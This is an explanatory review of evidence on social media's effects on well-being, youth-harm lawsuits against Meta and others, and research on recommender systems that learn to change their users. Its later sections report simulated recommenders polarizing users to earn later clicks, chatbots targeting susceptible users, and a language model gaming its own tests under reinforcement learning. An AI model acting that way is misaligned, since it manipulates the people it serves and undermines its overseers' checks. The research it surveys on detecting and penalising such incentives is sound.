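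Leaving Facebook freed an hour a day, and people reported spending more time watching television alone and more time with friends and family. Their overall well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations, although their answers to daily text messages about how they felt showed no significant change. About 80 percent said the break had been good for them. Several weeks after it ended, the people who had taken the break reported using the Facebook app 22 percent less than the control group.

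Even so, the median user wanted $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks, and a month without it lowered the price people demanded for a further month by at most 14 percent. In Kleinberg's model, users would be indifferent to losing a feed that made posts as irresistible as possible. Facebook in 2018 was evidently far from that point, or people valued other things about it, such as staying in touch. The price may also partly reflect a fear of missing out. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song cite work by Bursztyn and colleagues in which many users would have preferred a world without the platform but stayed because others did.

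The largest trial came from the same collaboration with Meta as the 2020 experiments on feeds and political attitudes. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid 27 percent of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election, and paid the others $25 to deactivate for only the first week. Everyone deactivated for at least a week so that the two groups would have similar ideas of what the study was about. Participants then reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

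| Trial | Change in use | Duration | Improvement in well-being (sd) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | None at all | 4 weeks | 0.09* |
| Payments, 2020 | 39% less | 3 weeks | 0.09* |
| Time limits, 2020 | About 16% less | 6 weeks | 0.04 |
| Facebook, 2020 election | None at all | 5 extra weeks | 0.060* |
| Instagram, 2020 election | None at all | 5 extra weeks | 0.041 |

Asterisks mark significant results. The Instagram result was significant on its own, but not after the team corrected for the 61 outcomes in the trial. The studies also measured different things. In the experiment with payments and time limits, the gains came mainly from better concentration, and neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, depression or anxiety.

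All five estimates are small and point in the same direction. Averaged over the three feelings and the two platforms, the election trial's result is equivalent to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". By comparison, a review the team cites found that psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy produced an average improvement of 0.27 standard deviations. But fewer than 1 percent of the people Meta invited completed the election trial, and those who would suffer most from losing the platform, or who are most attached to it, may not have volunteered.

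### Leaving a platform is not a test of its ranking

Deactivation removes the whole platform, not only its ranking, and participants in the election trial replaced most of the lost time with other apps. Data from their phones showed that people who left Facebook used it for 37 minutes a day less, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram spent all of the 20 minutes they saved on other apps, including TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat. The trial therefore mostly compares Facebook and Instagram with their rivals.

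The small effects in these trials don't show that ranking is nearly harmless, because if every engagement-ranked feed lowered mood equally, moving from one to another would not change mood, however harmful they all were. Nor are the effects evidence that ranking is harmful. Instagram and TikTok both use engagement ranking, so something else probably makes Instagram worse than TikTok, perhaps the kind of posts or the people who appear in them.

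A platform can also harm people without ranking anything. As Allcott and colleagues note, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin found that Facebook worsened students' mental health when it reached American colleges in 2004 and 2005, before it had a news feed.

Experiments that change only the feed would be more informative, but those described so far have not found a clear effect on well-being. They may have been too small. If leaving Facebook improves mood by 0.06 sd and ranking accounts for a third of that, a trial would need to detect an effect of 0.02 sd. Without a baseline survey, this would take about 39,000 people in each group, more than both samples in the election trial combined.

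### Adolescents and clinical harm

None of these trials included anyone under 18. The nearest evidence comes from women aged 18 to 24 in the election trial, whose mood improved by 0.111 sd when they left Instagram. No other group defined by age and sex improved by half as much. The team hadn't planned this comparison in advance, and the difference between the groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.062). The estimate for young women is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.002). If leaving had no effect on anyone, the chance of finding a result at least this strong among the 22 subgroup estimates the team highlights would be at most about 4 percent.

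A small shift in the average can matter for the number of severe cases. Suppose 10 percent of young women have symptoms severe enough for a diagnosis, and severity follows a bell curve. Shifting the curve by 0.111 standard deviations toward milder symptoms would lower the figure to 8.2 percent, or 18 fewer cases per thousand young women. This is only an illustration, because the trial used three questions about feelings and did not include diagnoses.

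Adolescents could be more vulnerable than these women. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song suggest adolescents may form habits more easily and be less aware of their self-control problems, though they may also gain more from social contact. Much of the wider debate relies on correlations, which are a poor substitute for trials. Unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time on their phones, for example, rather than the reverse. In the 2018 study, the correlational method would have greatly exaggerated Facebook's effect, and in the election data such methods were wrong in unpredictable directions.

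Between 2008 and 2022, mental health among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 sd on a standard measure of distress. Leaving Instagram for five weeks improved mood in this age group by about 17 percent of that amount. One person taking a break is very different from a whole generation growing up with the app, so this result does not show that Instagram caused 17 percent of the decline. A teenager who leaves Instagram while all their friends stay may even feel lonely.

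Studies of school phone bans avoid this problem because whole classes change together, and some found better well-being or grades. But they test the effect of removing phones, not of ranking feeds. New York's SAFE for Kids Act prohibits algorithmically curated feeds for under-18s without parental consent while leaving the platforms available. Comparing teenagers in New York with those in similar states, before and after platforms comply, could therefore isolate the effect of ranking much better than a deactivation trial.

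### The youth-harm lawsuits

Thousands of American lawsuits accuse social media companies of knowingly addicting children, and they have revealed some internal research. *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (Insurance Journal, 2025) describes a filing by school districts about Project Mercury, a study that Meta and the survey firm Nielsen ran in 2020. According to the filing, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filing alleges that Meta then ended the work and blamed the result on negative media coverage, although one employee insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison.

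Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed, according to HackerNoon's *meta accused of burying research that linked facebook usage to teen depression*. The headline refers to teenagers, but the quoted findings concern "people who stopped using Facebook" and don't mention teenagers. The findings agree in direction with the published trials, including the election trial that Meta helped run that same year and had no power to suppress. Project Mercury therefore adds little to what is known about the effect on users, but it matters in court, where what the company knew is also at issue.

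In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury in the first of the cases to reach trial found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and in July, Meta appealed (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

A civil jury decides whether a defendant's conduct probably harmed one particular person, which could be true even if the average effect on users were zero. These cases also concern design features other than ranking. According to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026), the two teenagers in the second Los Angeles trial blamed their compulsive use on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Such features can prolong a visit whatever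 order the posts are in.

That trial never reached a verdict. TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both plaintiffs, Meta settled with the second during jury selection, and Snap settled with both on 2 November, as Law360 reported in *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. The first school district due for trial had also settled with all the companies.

The largest settlement came in August, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children to end claims by 47 states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). A New Mexico judge's separate $25 billion penalty against Meta in October concerned privacy and hate speech. Because settled cases end without a ruling on whether the companies' products caused the harm, the March verdict, now under appeal, is still the only one from the Los Angeles cases.

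## When changing the user helps the system reach its target

Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that an algorithm could also learn to change its users without anyone at the company intending it. His argument doesn't depend on what the companies in the youth-harm lawsuits knew or intended.

### Russell's claim and a simpler explanation

Russell describes feeds that maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what the feed shows. He argues that the algorithm succeeds by changing users' preferences so that they become more predictable, rather than simply showing users things they like. According to Russell, people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm learns to push users towards the extremes. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

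Such a system can get more clicks from predictable users, even if they like no more posts overall. Suppose one person clicks on half of all left-wing posts and half of all right-wing posts, while another clicks on 90 percent of one kind and 10 percent of the other. Once a feed has identified which kind the second person prefers, it can show them only that kind and get 0.9 clicks per post, but it can't get more than 0.5 from the first person.

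zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do this but doubted that any system was doing it yet. Changing people is hard, so noise would probably swamp any benefit, as would the larger gain from showing people what they already click on.

A commenter called reallyeli offered a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximises clicks shows it to them. Seeing it may make them more extreme and lead them to click on more of it, but that change is a by-product. Another commenter asked what it would mean for a model to radicalise people "intentionally", since training just selects whichever model scores best. reallyeli agreed that the word was unclear and suggested asking instead whether the change in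 users is part of why that model scored best.

Watching the feed and its users can't settle this, because both explanations predict extreme posts and increasingly extreme users. zdgroff proposed giving one group of people a recommender and another group none, then checking whose behaviour was easier to predict. This experiment could show that recommenders change people, but not that the change explains what the algorithm learned to recommend.

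### A two-step example

Suppose a system shows a user two posts in a row and earns a point for each click. The user clicks on content A with probability 0.6, and seeing it has no lasting effect. The user clicks on content B with probability 0.5, but seeing it makes the user more interested, so if the second post is also B, the user clicks on it with probability 0.8.

A learner trained only on the immediate click picks A, since 0.6 is more than 0.5. A learner trained on total clicks over both steps picks B, which brings 0.1 fewer expected clicks in the first step but makes the user more likely to click in the second. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 clicks, compared with 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for showing A twice.

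If the user clicks on B with probability 0.7 from the start, both learners pick B regardless of how it affects the user. The user changes as much as before, but training did not reward the one-step learner for that change.

We can test this by retraining the two-step learner with the second click calculated as if the user had stayed the same, so that the user's change doesn't affect the reward. We then check whether the learned policy differs.

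| Probability of a first click on B | One-step learner | Two-step learner | Two-step learner, change excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | A | A | A |
| 0.5 | A | B | A |
| 0.7 | B | B | B |

The change in the user explains the choice of B only in the middle row. With two posts, this happens whenever the first probability is between 0.4 and 0.6. Over ten posts the range is much wider, because showing B once allows up to 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 expected clicks later, while showing A ten times brings only 6. B is then worth showing even if nobody clicks on it the first time.

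Long horizons also weaken zdgroff's objection that the effects are too small to matter. If B raised the chance of a click by only 0.002 on each of the next 100 posts, it would bring 0.2 extra clicks, twice what the system gives up by not showing A first. Detecting that gain would take about 9,400 people per group, if clicks are independent. A platform has enough users for a broad category such as partisan videos, but not for each of millions of posts. So the noise objection still has some force, and a system would have to learn about kinds of content rather than individual posts.

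A two-step learner can look ahead without changing anyone's preferences. It might recommend the first episode of a series because the user will then watch the rest, or try different topics on a new user to find out what they like. Comparing it with a one-step learner is therefore not enough to show that a system changes its users, and whoever runs the test must also decide what counts as a change. zdgroff thought that introducing someone to a new channel didn't count, while another commenter, Ozzie Gooen, saw only a slight distinction between information and preferences.

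### Why training on immediate clicks may not be enough

Read literally, Russell's click-through maximiser learns only from the immediate click, so it would gain nothing from changing its users. X's published formula also mostly adds up predictions of how a user will respond to a single post. But *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that a system can sometimes learn to exploit later effects even if its developers train it only on immediate results.

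"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" defines an incentive as present if some behaviour would improve the system's performance. The incentive is revealed if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it wouldn't. Training on immediate reward is supposed to hide any incentive to change users. A distributional shift is a change in the data a system receives, and it is auto-induced if the system's own behaviour causes it. A recommender can cause such a shift by changing what its users want or by driving some of them away.

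In one of the paper's tests, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self or defect against it. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next turn. A learner trained only on the current turn's reward should defect every time, and with a standard algorithm it nearly always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, although each still trained only on its current reward. Selection had favoured learners that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

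Another common algorithm, Q-learning, could fail without any such selection. It estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time, even though the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards. The algorithm usually repeated its previous action, so cooperation tended to coincide with the reward for having cooperated on the turn before.

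The team also simulated a news site, assuming that showing people an article always makes them more interested in its topic, and that people visit more often if the site shows them what they like. Users' interests therefore had to shift, so the experiment tested only whether the training method made the shift larger. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Above 60 percent accuracy, the method caused larger shifts than ordinary training did at the same accuracy, so better predictions alone don't explain the difference. Below 60 percent, it caused smaller shifts than ordinary training did.

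As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried "context swapping", which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from any changes it made. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

Companies also select among versions of their systems when they keep the ranking weights that did best in a launch test. Weights that changed users in a way that made them use the app more could win the test, even if every prediction in the formula concerned only the next click. The simulations were not designed to test this. A launch test leaves little time for such a change to increase use, but companies judge their teams over longer periods, which leave more time.

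### Polarizing users to earn later clicks

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied systems that look ahead by design. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise a reward, which can include rewards that arrive much later. The paper defines user tampering in almost the same way as the test above. A recommender exploits it if, in at least one situation s,

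π(s) ≠ π′(s)

where π is the policy the system learned and π′ is the policy the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences.

One simulated system recommends 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point per click. A "strong left" user starts with a 0.4 probability of clicking on left-wing articles and 0.1 for each of the other two kinds. The simulation assumes that seeing an article from the opposing side makes users more partisan. Each time, their probability of clicking on their own side's articles is multiplied by a factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum probability of 0.75.

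This means that polarizing the user can increase clicks. Suppose the factor is always 1.1 (an invented value). Showing the strong-left user only left-wing articles would produce 12 clicks on average. Showing seven right-wing articles first would produce only 0.7 clicks on average, but it would raise the probability of a click on a left-wing article to the maximum. The remaining 23 articles, all left-wing, would then produce 17.25 clicks on average, for a total of about 18.

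The Q-learning system learned a strategy of this kind. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their politics, showed them mainly right-wing articles in the second quarter, and then switched to left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whom the simulation didn't allow it to polarize, it recommended what they already liked. The strategy also worked on types of users that weren't included in its training.

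The researchers didn't train the comparison policy π′, but their conclusion is still reasonable. Left-wing users rarely clicked on right-wing articles, so once the system had identified a user as left-wing, there was little reason to show that user right-wing articles except for the articles' effect on the user.

It is much less certain that real users would react this way. The assumption draws on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization. But when Facebook cut users' exposure to like-minded sources by about a third in 2020, polarization didn't detectably change. That would be surprising if seeing more content from other sources had a strong effect.

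A crude alternative earned about as many clicks as the polarizing strategy. It recommended articles at random for the first ten and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept producing the polarizing strategy even though another policy did nearly as well. The result could also be encouraging, since it suggests that a platform could give up the polarizing strategy and lose few clicks. But the alternative also polarized people somewhat, because about a third of its random recommendations came from the opposing side.

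### Predicting and penalising preference shifts

A company would ideally find out what a recommender does to people before releasing it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes training a model on records of what past recommenders showed people and what they chose. The model infers each person's current preferences and predicts how those preferences will change. The company can then test a new recommender on simulated users and see how their preferences change.

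The method judges whether a shift in preferences is acceptable by comparing it with changes that the designers consider safe. One comparison assumes that preferences never change. The other uses the "natural" change that would occur if the system recommended items at random. The new recommender passes if the items people chose under it would also have been valuable to them with these other preferences, and fails if the items are valuable only given the preferences it produced. Developers can add both comparisons to the training objective to penalise the recommender for changing people in ways the designers don't consider safe.

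The test used simulated users whose preferences were points on a circle. In some regions of the circle, users chose less randomly, so the system could get more engagement from them. Users also tended to adopt preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy. The table shows the total value of their choices according to three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Preferences they ended up with | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences |
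|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Look-ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Look-ahead, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first column of numbers shows what an engagement metric would record, and the unpenalised look-ahead recommender scores highest on it. But its users' choices had slightly negative value when judged by their original preferences. The one-step recommender also shifted users' preferences, though less, so a company can't rule out such shifts just by avoiding look-ahead.

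The penalty prevented most of this but reduced the look-ahead recommender's engagement by 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call the reduction slight, but few companies would agree. Engagement was only about 8 percent lower than with the ordinary one-step recommender, which is probably the fairer comparison for a company that doesn't yet use look-ahead.

Those results depend on perfect knowledge of how users change. When the team instead used a model trained on 7,500 simulated histories, the penalised recommender still did much better than the unpenalised one. However, the model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's combined score, putting it at 8.9 when the true score was 6.3. A company relying on such a model could underestimate the problem.

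The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which a look-ahead system would benefit from changing users' preferences, and they say not all real settings will be like that. The method also relies on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, which nobody can check by observing preferences directly. A random feed isn't a neutral baseline either, because it would show people a lot they never asked for.

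In the simulations, "preferences" also means only whatever determines the user's next choice. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) separates short-term wants from goals, identity and values, all of which can change at different speeds. A feed could make someone crave cooking videos without affecting anything that person considers important. The paper argues that developers should govern how AI systems shape all of these, but it includes no experiments.

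There may be no straightforward way to choose which changes in users to allow. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight natural ways of defining what a system should optimise when it can influence what people want. Each may either permit undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical. For example, a rule that protects people's current preferences would also penalise a news feed if a reader developed an interest in a subject they had never heard of.

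### Objectives that ignore the path through the user

Developers could avoid deciding which preferences are good by removing any reward for changing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call something "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, such as a person's political beliefs. They train the system to maximise the effect of its actions on reward, excluding any effect that comes from changing something delicate.

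The developer first chooses a default for how the delicate part develops, such as how it would change under random recommendations, or no change at all. The training process then scores each action as if the delicate part had developed that way. In the two-step example, with no change as the default, B would earn 0.5 for the first post and at most 0.6 for the second. The total would be at most 1.1, so the learner would pick A.

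The system still responds to changes that it didn't set out to cause. The paper illustrates this with a robot fetching ice cream. The long route earns 1 point because the ice cream melts, and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. A learner with the path-specific objective takes the long route, because it is trained as if the person will stay there whatever the robot does. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short route. Likewise, a recommender trained this way could follow a user's new interest in politics without having been rewarded for creating it.

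Farquhar and colleagues tried three versions of this objective on the simulated news site from *Hidden Incentives*. All three slowed the drift in users' interests but did not stop it. They caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15 percent to training time. Even a random recommender caused some drift, because the simulated users were designed to become more interested in whatever they saw. Accurate recommendations sped up the drift by showing users the same topics repeatedly.

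A path-specific objective therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. The researchers suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. But they also consider a user for whom the most interesting content happens to be radicalising. reallyeli's explanation applies here too, and a path-specific objective would not prevent the harm, because the system would still show B to someone who clicks on it with probability 0.7.

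The method is also difficult to apply outside a simulation. It requires knowing how a person would have behaved after seeing a post if the post had not changed them, and no experiment can show the same person in both conditions. Developers therefore need a model of the user or further assumptions. They also have to separate the delicate part from everything else, which is hard when interests, beliefs and habits overlap.

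*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) needs no such model of the user. The training rewards each action for its immediate result plus an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be later, and never for what actually happens later. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write trivially easy tests. MONA didn't, and the resulting code did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

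In a feed, this method would reward a post for its immediate click plus a person's judgement of its later value. If that person saw no value in making the user keener on B, the system would have no reason to show B at 0.5. It would still show B at 0.7, because the method, according to the researchers, can't prevent undesirable actions that earn a high reward immediately. They also don't recommend the method for today's systems, because it can reduce performance and they consider the current risks limited.

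### What deployed systems do

Nobody appears to have shown that a deployed feed chooses content because of how it changes users. All of the recommender experiments above used simulated people, and each simulation assumed that recommendations change what people want. The experiments show that some training methods will exploit this effect if it exists and is large enough. Chatbots trained on the approval of simulated users have also learned to target those who are susceptible.

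Russell's mechanism usually needs a system that looks ahead, and such systems are no longer hypothetical. A commenter on zdgroff's post noted that Facebook had at least experimented with using reinforcement learning to adjust its notifications, though it was unclear whether a one-step method would have worked as well. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) says that the industry commonly trains recommenders to predict brief engagement, but it describes one system that instead forecasts how strongly users will form a lasting listening habit. The system's designers assume that recommendations help create such habits, so changing the user's behaviour is part of their aim.

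*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest ranking system that credits a recommended image with what the user does later in the session, such as saving or downloading other images. Actions that come sooner count for more. In A/B tests, rewarding later downloads and screenshots raised the number of sessions with at least one meaningful action by 0.36 percent and weekly users by about 0.1 percent. Pinterest now uses such rewards in its main feed, related images, search and notifications.

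This comes close to the two-step learner, since an image can rank higher because of the clicks that follow it. But the credit mostly stops at the end of the session, so there is little reward for slowly changing what someone wants. The training data also don't show whether an image caused what happened after it, since someone in the mood to save things will save a lot whatever they saw first.

Pinterest also gives double weight in training to images that users engaged with outside their established interests. The share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18 percent. If users developed new interests, that effect was intended, because the developers had built it into the objective. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the interests were new or the system had only discovered existing ones. The two are easy to confuse. In the model used in *Unintended Consequences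 of Recommender System Interventions*, a feed can undergo a lasting change just because the system has corrected its estimate of the user's tastes.

Pinterest could apply the test from the two-step example to its own system. It would show some users images of randomly chosen kinds, and later show everyone the same fixed set, to measure how the earlier images had changed what people respond to. It would then subtract the later engagement caused by that change from the reward, retrain the system and compare its recommendations with the original ones. If the recommendations stayed the same, the change in users would not explain what the system had learned to show.

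Outsiders can't do this, because it requires retraining the recommender. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) conclude that nobody can rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it, because there is no agreed definition of manipulation and no reliable way to measure it. Without such measurements, nobody can support Russell's stronger claim that feeds were already doing so in 2019.

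## Feedback through retraining and through content producers

Platforms train their recommenders on how people responded to earlier recommendations, which creates a feedback loop. Content producers create another loop, because they notice which posts do well and make more like them. Both loops can enlarge a side effect even if nothing in training rewards the system for changing anyone.

### When a model changes its own training data

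*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it predicts. Its example is a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Developers normally choose a model's parameters, θ, to minimise its average error on a fixed body of data. With performative predictions, each model produces its own data. Let D(θ) be the distribution of cases that arises once a model with parameters θ is in use, and ℓ(Z; θ) the model's error on a case Z. The model's performative risk is then

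PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A company rarely knows how D depends on θ, so it keeps retraining on whatever data the previous model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

Retraining settles down when it reaches a model that already fits the data it generates as well as possible. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, and prove that retraining converges to one if

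ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes. The error function has to be smooth and bowl-shaped, with β limiting how abruptly its slope can change and γ measuring how steeply its sides curve up. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so retraining converges to that model if εβ/γ is below 1.

The coin-flipping example can also describe a feed that shows only sport and news. Suppose the model predicts that a user will click on a sports post with probability 0.5 + θ and on a news post with probability 0.5 − θ. The true probabilities are 0.5 + (0.1 + 0.3θ) for sport and 0.5 − (0.1 + 0.3θ) for news. The user slightly prefers sport to begin with, and prefers it more when the feed treats them as a sports fan. If θ starts at 0, repeated retraining moves it to 0.1, then 0.13, then 0.139, and it settles at about 0.143. The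 user's chance of clicking on sport rises from 0.6 to 0.643 and stays there. Feedback has made the preference, measured as the margin above 0.5, 43 percent stronger.

The model with the lowest performative risk has θ = 0.25, which differs from the stable model. It predicts a 0.75 chance of a click on sport when the true chance is 0.675. This exaggerates the user's interest, but the exaggeration makes the user more one-sided and so easier to predict, which is the effect Russell worries about. Ordinary retraining still changes the user as a by-product, but it doesn't find this model, because each round only fits data that already exist.

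Retraining may also never settle on one model. If people always do the opposite of what the model predicts, as when a forecast that a beach will be empty draws a crowd, the model flips back and forth. *Performative Prediction* shows that retraining can fail to converge when any one of the theorem's conditions does not hold. When retraining does converge, the resulting model can still be poor. In one example in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), it converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

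Large feeds use neural networks, whose error functions aren't bowl-shaped in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extends the approach to them by describing how the data respond to a model's predictions rather than to its parameters. To apply either result, a company would have to measure how strongly its users respond to a change in the model. It would then know whether its predictions will settle down, but not whether its users are better off.

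### The sleep reminders that kept people up

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, by Luo, Yao and Zhang, provides the most detailed field evidence on retraining. It studies a campaign against late-night scrolling on one of China's largest short-video platforms. The platform had 28 celebrities record clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10 percent of its users. The boost ended for each user once a clip had appeared in their feed, so it changed at most one video for a typical user, who receives about 400 a day.

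The researchers compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 control users. During the campaign, treated users spent 14.75 percent more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18 percent more time on it overall. Their late-night use was still 6.9 percent higher in the week after the campaign and 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week. Their total use stayed almost 1 percent higher for six weeks, but the weekly estimates were of borderline statistical significance.

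Only 18.5 percent of treated users received a clip, compared with 2.3 percent of the control group, who could still come across one without the boost. If the clips caused the whole difference in app use between the groups, people who saw one because of the boost used the app 93 percent more at night and 13.5 percent more overall. One short video is unlikely to do that by itself, so something must have amplified its effect.

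Luo, Yao and Zhang think the recommender was the cause. In their account, it had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos and rarely showed them any, so it collected little data that could correct the estimate. The campaign forced it to show these users one, they responded, and the system updated its estimate of their tastes.

Their model includes an "inaction zone", because a platform doesn't revise its recommendations after every small signal. It does so only if

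w × |true interest − estimated interest| > threshold

where w is the weight of the new evidence. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 1 a user's true interest is 0.6, the system's estimate is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.1. Ordinary browsing, with a weight of 0.1, would move the estimate by 0.04, which is too little to change anything. If the campaign raised the weight to 0.5, the estimate would move by 0.2, and the recommendations would still be different after the campaign ended.

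### Did the recommender learn, or did people form a habit?

If the recommender had learned something about its users, the mix of videos in their feeds should have changed. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, games took up a 3.9 percent larger share of treated users' feeds and anime a 2.5 percent larger share, while books lost 2.4 percent and cars 1.8 percent. Across 38 categories, the largest gains tended to be in those already common in the feeds of people who liked celebrity videos. But celebrity entertainment itself gained only 0.6 percent, which is odd if the system had learned that these users were interested in celebrities.

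The clips might also have worked as advertisements for celebrity videos and similar content. To test this, the researchers calculated what share of the recommended videos people played. That share rose in almost every category, and the rise had no clear relation to how closely a category was linked to celebrities, which counts against advertising. People didn't simply grow fonder of the app either, since they spent no more time on its livestreams, which the experiment didn't affect. Persuasion and novelty should both have worn off soon after the clips disappeared.

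Habit is harder to rule out. Luo, Yao and Zhang argue that a habit would repeat old viewing patterns and not change the mix of videos. But people may want different videos at 2 a.m. than at noon, and the recommender takes the time of day into account. If the campaign week left people in the habit of staying up, their feeds would have contained more of the videos recommended at night, even if the recommender had learned nothing new about them. The effect on late-night use halved within a week and then faded slowly, as a habit might. In the 2020 experiment that paid people to use their apps less, about a fifth of the reduction remained six weeks after the payments ended. But habit can't explain why the clips first kept people up, so the recommender's learning may have started the effect and habit may have prolonged it.

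The theory also implies that the system should learn most about people to whom it had shown a moderate amount of celebrity content, because its predictions about the others were already fairly certain. The estimates follow this pattern, with the largest gain in celebrity recommendations (1.7 percent) in the middle fifth of users. But none of the differences between the groups is statistically significant, so the pattern is only weak evidence for the theory.

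Among people who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use fell by about 2.4 percent, though the drop was significant only at the 10 percent level. The reminders may have worked as intended on people who were usually asleep at that hour.

The platform could separate learning from habit by excluding responses to the clips from the training data for a random half of the treated users. If late-night use then stayed high only in the other half, the recommender's learning would be the cause. In either case, the campaign did not change the objective. The ranking score still rewarded viewing time at 3 a.m., so whatever the system learned from the reminders could only help it increase viewing.

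### Clickbait and quality as a package

Performative prediction describes how data respond to a model without asking why. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, contrasts this with models that start from what people want, which is how theorists usually study producers. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who compete for a place in a feed. Each creator chooses how much to spend on quality, which users like, and on clickbait, which they dislike. Both raise engagement, but clickbait is cheaper. With invented numbers, a simple version is

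engagement = quality + clickbait

cost to the creator = quality + 0.1 × clickbait

value to the user = 0.2 + quality − clickbait

The platform recommends the post with the highest engagement, but users won't open a post with negative value. A creator earns 1 if the platform recommends their post, so no creator spends more than 1.

| Clickbait | Quality | Engagement | Cost to creator | Value to user |
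|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.90 | 0 |

Immorlica and colleagues prove that ranking posts by engagement can leave users worse off than recommending posts at random. In their model, clickbait is the easiest way for a creator to outrank a rival, but once a post contains more than 0.2 units of it, the creator has to add just enough quality to stop users from leaving. Clickbait and quality therefore rise together, and the clickbait cancels out everything users would have gained from the quality. If the platform recommended posts at random, creators would make no effort, and users would get a benefit of 0.2 from each plain post.

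Making clickbait more expensive for creators can also reduce quality. If its cost rose from 0.1 to 0.5 per unit, the most quality a creator could afford to supply would fall from 0.89 to 0.60, because a competitive post needs both clickbait and quality. Ranking by quality alone would avoid this problem and, in some cases, produce more engagement once creators had adapted, but platforms can't observe quality directly.

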